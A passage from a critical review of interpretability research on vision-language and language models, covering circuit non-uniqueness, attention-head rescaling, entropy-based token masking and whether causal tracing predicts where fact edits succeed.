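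The 96% figure slightly overstates how much performance the compressed context preserves, because guessing already gives 50%. The compressed context keeps about 90% of the model's advantage over guessing. The share of photos for which the model answered every question correctly fell from 70.6% to 64.5%. The size of the reduction in context is also unclear. The paper variously describes the compressed context as 20, 15 and at least 12 times smaller, but the token counts it reports are 201 and 1,695, a factor of about eight.

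Keeping 2% of the image tokens instead of 5% lowered accuracy from 81.5% to 77.2%. Those tokens alone gave only 62.4%, about the same as the stored request alone, so neither was enough by itself. It is less clear that the model needs the tokens with the most attention, since Hannan and colleagues' models could still answer simple questions after losing a random 99% of their image tokens. Keeping a random 5% would be the natural control.

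### Different explanations that pass the same tests

Even a perfect score does not guarantee that an explanation is unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for every candidate circuit to be checked. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers found many circuits within it that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, and several valid interpretations of each circuit's neurons.

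Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. To compute XOR, a network could check whether at least one input is on and rule out the case where both are, or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". These algorithms have different intermediate steps but always give the same answer. They tested two candidate algorithms and found perfect matches for both in the same network, each in several places. The matches held even when they changed the supposed intermediate values and compared the results.

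XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit can match by coincidence more easily than it could on questions about photos. But a large model contains far more candidate circuits, too many to check. In vision-language models, several different sets of heads would probably pass an isolation test, because Kim and colleagues found that different heads can substitute for one another in naming an object.

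Méloux and colleagues point out that a unique explanation may not always be necessary. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably. But a claim about the route that information normally takes is about one particular pathway, and an isolation test alone cannot establish it.

### Strengthening helpful heads and weakening harmful ones

Wang and colleagues rescaled the outputs of attention heads to improve LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, a model related to BLIP-2. To choose the heads, they masked one at a time, replacing its output with the average output of the other heads in its layer. They counted a head as helpful if masking it lowered the probability of the right answer on questions the model had answered correctly, and as harmful if masking it raised that probability on questions the model had got wrong. They then multiplied the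 outputs of helpful heads by $1+\lambda$ and those of harmful heads by $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the head's effect.

| Change to the heads | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 87.0% |
| Remove 10 random heads | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| Remove the 10 most helpful heads | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| Remove the 10 most harmful heads | 88.5% | 90.9% |
| Rescale both groups | 89.5% | 91.7% |

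The random heads show that removing ten heads does not matter in general. They are a less suitable control for the rescaling, which also amplifies some outputs. A better control would rescale random heads by the same factors.

Wang and colleagues measured these accuracies on the same questions they used to choose the heads. Some improvement was therefore likely, since the harmful heads are the ones whose removal helped most on the model's mistakes. But they also chose heads from random samples of the questions and tested LLaVA on the full set. Average accuracy rose by 2.7 points with a 10% sample and by 4.9 with a 20% sample, compared with 5.5 when they used all the questions. Most of the gain therefore carries over to new questions of the same kind.

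The improvement is smaller on a different benchmark, POPE, which asks whether an object is in a photo. There, the heads chosen on the original questions raised LLaVA's accuracy by 0.8 points on two sets of questions and 1.8 on the third. The model found more of the objects that were present, with recall rising from about 77% to 80%. But if half of the answers should be "yes", as the reported scores imply, wrong "yes" answers also became more common on the first two sets, rising from about 5% to 7% and from 10% to 11%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model saying "yes" more readily, not from better vision.

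The location of the harmful heads suggests the same conclusion. Three heads are harmful for questions about attributes, objects and relations, and these three are in LLaVA's last three layers. Wang and colleagues report that harmful heads often attend to distracting background. But a head that simply pushes the model toward "no" could also look harmful on all three kinds of questions. Comparing the model's "yes" rate before and after the edit would help show which explanation is right.

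### Blocking distracting image tokens

A knockout can also improve a model's answers. Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, stopped text tokens from attending to image tokens that seemed irrelevant. For each image token $i$, they took the highest attention $d_i^{\ell}$ between it and any text token in layer $\ell$, and computed how evenly this attention was spread over the layers:

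$$E_i = -\sum_{\ell} p_i^{\ell}\log p_i^{\ell}, \qquad p_i^{\ell} = \frac{d_i^{\ell}}{\sum_m d_i^m}$$

Tokens on relevant objects tend to receive a burst of attention in certain layers, which gives them low entropy $E_i$. Liu and colleagues masked the tokens with the highest entropy. For each image, they tried masking between 10% and 90% of the image tokens and chose the share that changed the overall distribution of attention most, so the method works without knowing the correct answers. The table shows LLaVA-1.5's scores on questions about small details (V*), everyday scenes (RealWorldQA) and counting (CountBench).

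| Image tokens blocked | V* | RealWorldQA | CountBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 55.6 | 47.0 |
| High entropy | 50.3 | 60.5 | 50.1 |
| Random | 40.3 | 55.7 | 45.6 |
| Low entropy | 38.7 | 53.2 | 45.2 |

The random knockout blocks the same number of tokens, so the gain must depend on which tokens are blocked and cannot come only from raising the remaining attention weights. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also improved, by 6.3, 6.0 and 2.4 points.

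The last row fits the explanation less well. If the low-entropy tokens held the information needed for the answer, blocking them should hurt performance much more than blocking random tokens, but the difference is at most 2.5 points. The model may get the same information from neighboring tokens, since image tokens can still attend to the blocked ones. Or it may guess many of these answers from the general scene. The experiment is good evidence that some image tokens distract LLaVA, but weaker evidence that entropy identifies the tokens it relies on.

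Masking also raised LLaVA's accuracy on POPE from 85.4% to 88.7%. Schaumlöffel and colleagues cite another attempt to reduce such hallucinations, a 2026 paper by Li and colleagues that traces object representations across layers.

### Where tracing points and where edits work

If researchers find out where a model stores a fact, one would expect that to be the best place to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on the text-only model GPT-J. They took 652 facts that the model knew, such as the country a university is in. For each one, they added noise to the subject and restored the feed-forward outputs of five neighboring layers at a time to see where the right answer came back. They then used ROME, a method that changes the weights of a single layer, to make the model give a false answer. They scored each edit by how much of the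 possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

The tracing results hardly predicted where an edit would work. Their correlation with edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

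The average score was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. This leaves little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the variation explained by the choice of layer probably comes from the failure in the last layer. But the conclusion also held when they tried editing methods other than ROME, and other goals such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most when the edit had to restore the right answer for a noisy subject, which is almost the same task as tracing.

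Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence for a mechanism, because edits to many components that normally play no part in producing an answer may still change it. By the same logic, a failed edit does not refute a tracing result. Hase and colleagues still consider tracing informative about where the model carries a fact, and conclude that editing tests something different.

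Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found something similar in vision-language models. They had measured the crossover layer, where the visible color of a recolored object overtakes its usual color, and wanted to use it to make models report what they see. From 200 examples, they computed the average difference between hidden states for recolored and ordinary photos, and added it to every token's state at one layer. In InternVL2-8B, this raised accuracy by 3.4 points at layer 3 and by 2.4 at layers 6 and 13. Editing near the crossover had little effect, with no change at layer 19 and a gain of 0.3 points at layer 26. They call layer 26 the crossover in this experiment, but give an average of about 21 elsewhere.

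Another version of the edit adjusts 100 separate features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits hidden states into simpler parts. Across both versions and three models, the gains ranged from 1.4 to 3.8 points. The test photos were separate from the 200 examples, but these figures are for whichever of five layers worked best on the test photos, so they are probably somewhat too high. Some gains also depend on very few changed answers. For LLaVA-1.5, the edit corrected six answers out of 293 and made two correct ones wrong, a gain of 1.4 points that could easily be chance.

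Testing the edit on a third set of photos, used only after choosing the layer, would remove the selection effect. Random vectors of the same length would show how much any disturbance helps. Kang and colleagues' results on spatial questions suggest that such vectors can change many answers. Testing on ordinary photos would be just as informative, because all the test photos show objects in unusual colors. An edit that merely discourages the usual color would do well on a blue banana but might stop the model from calling a yellow banana yellow.
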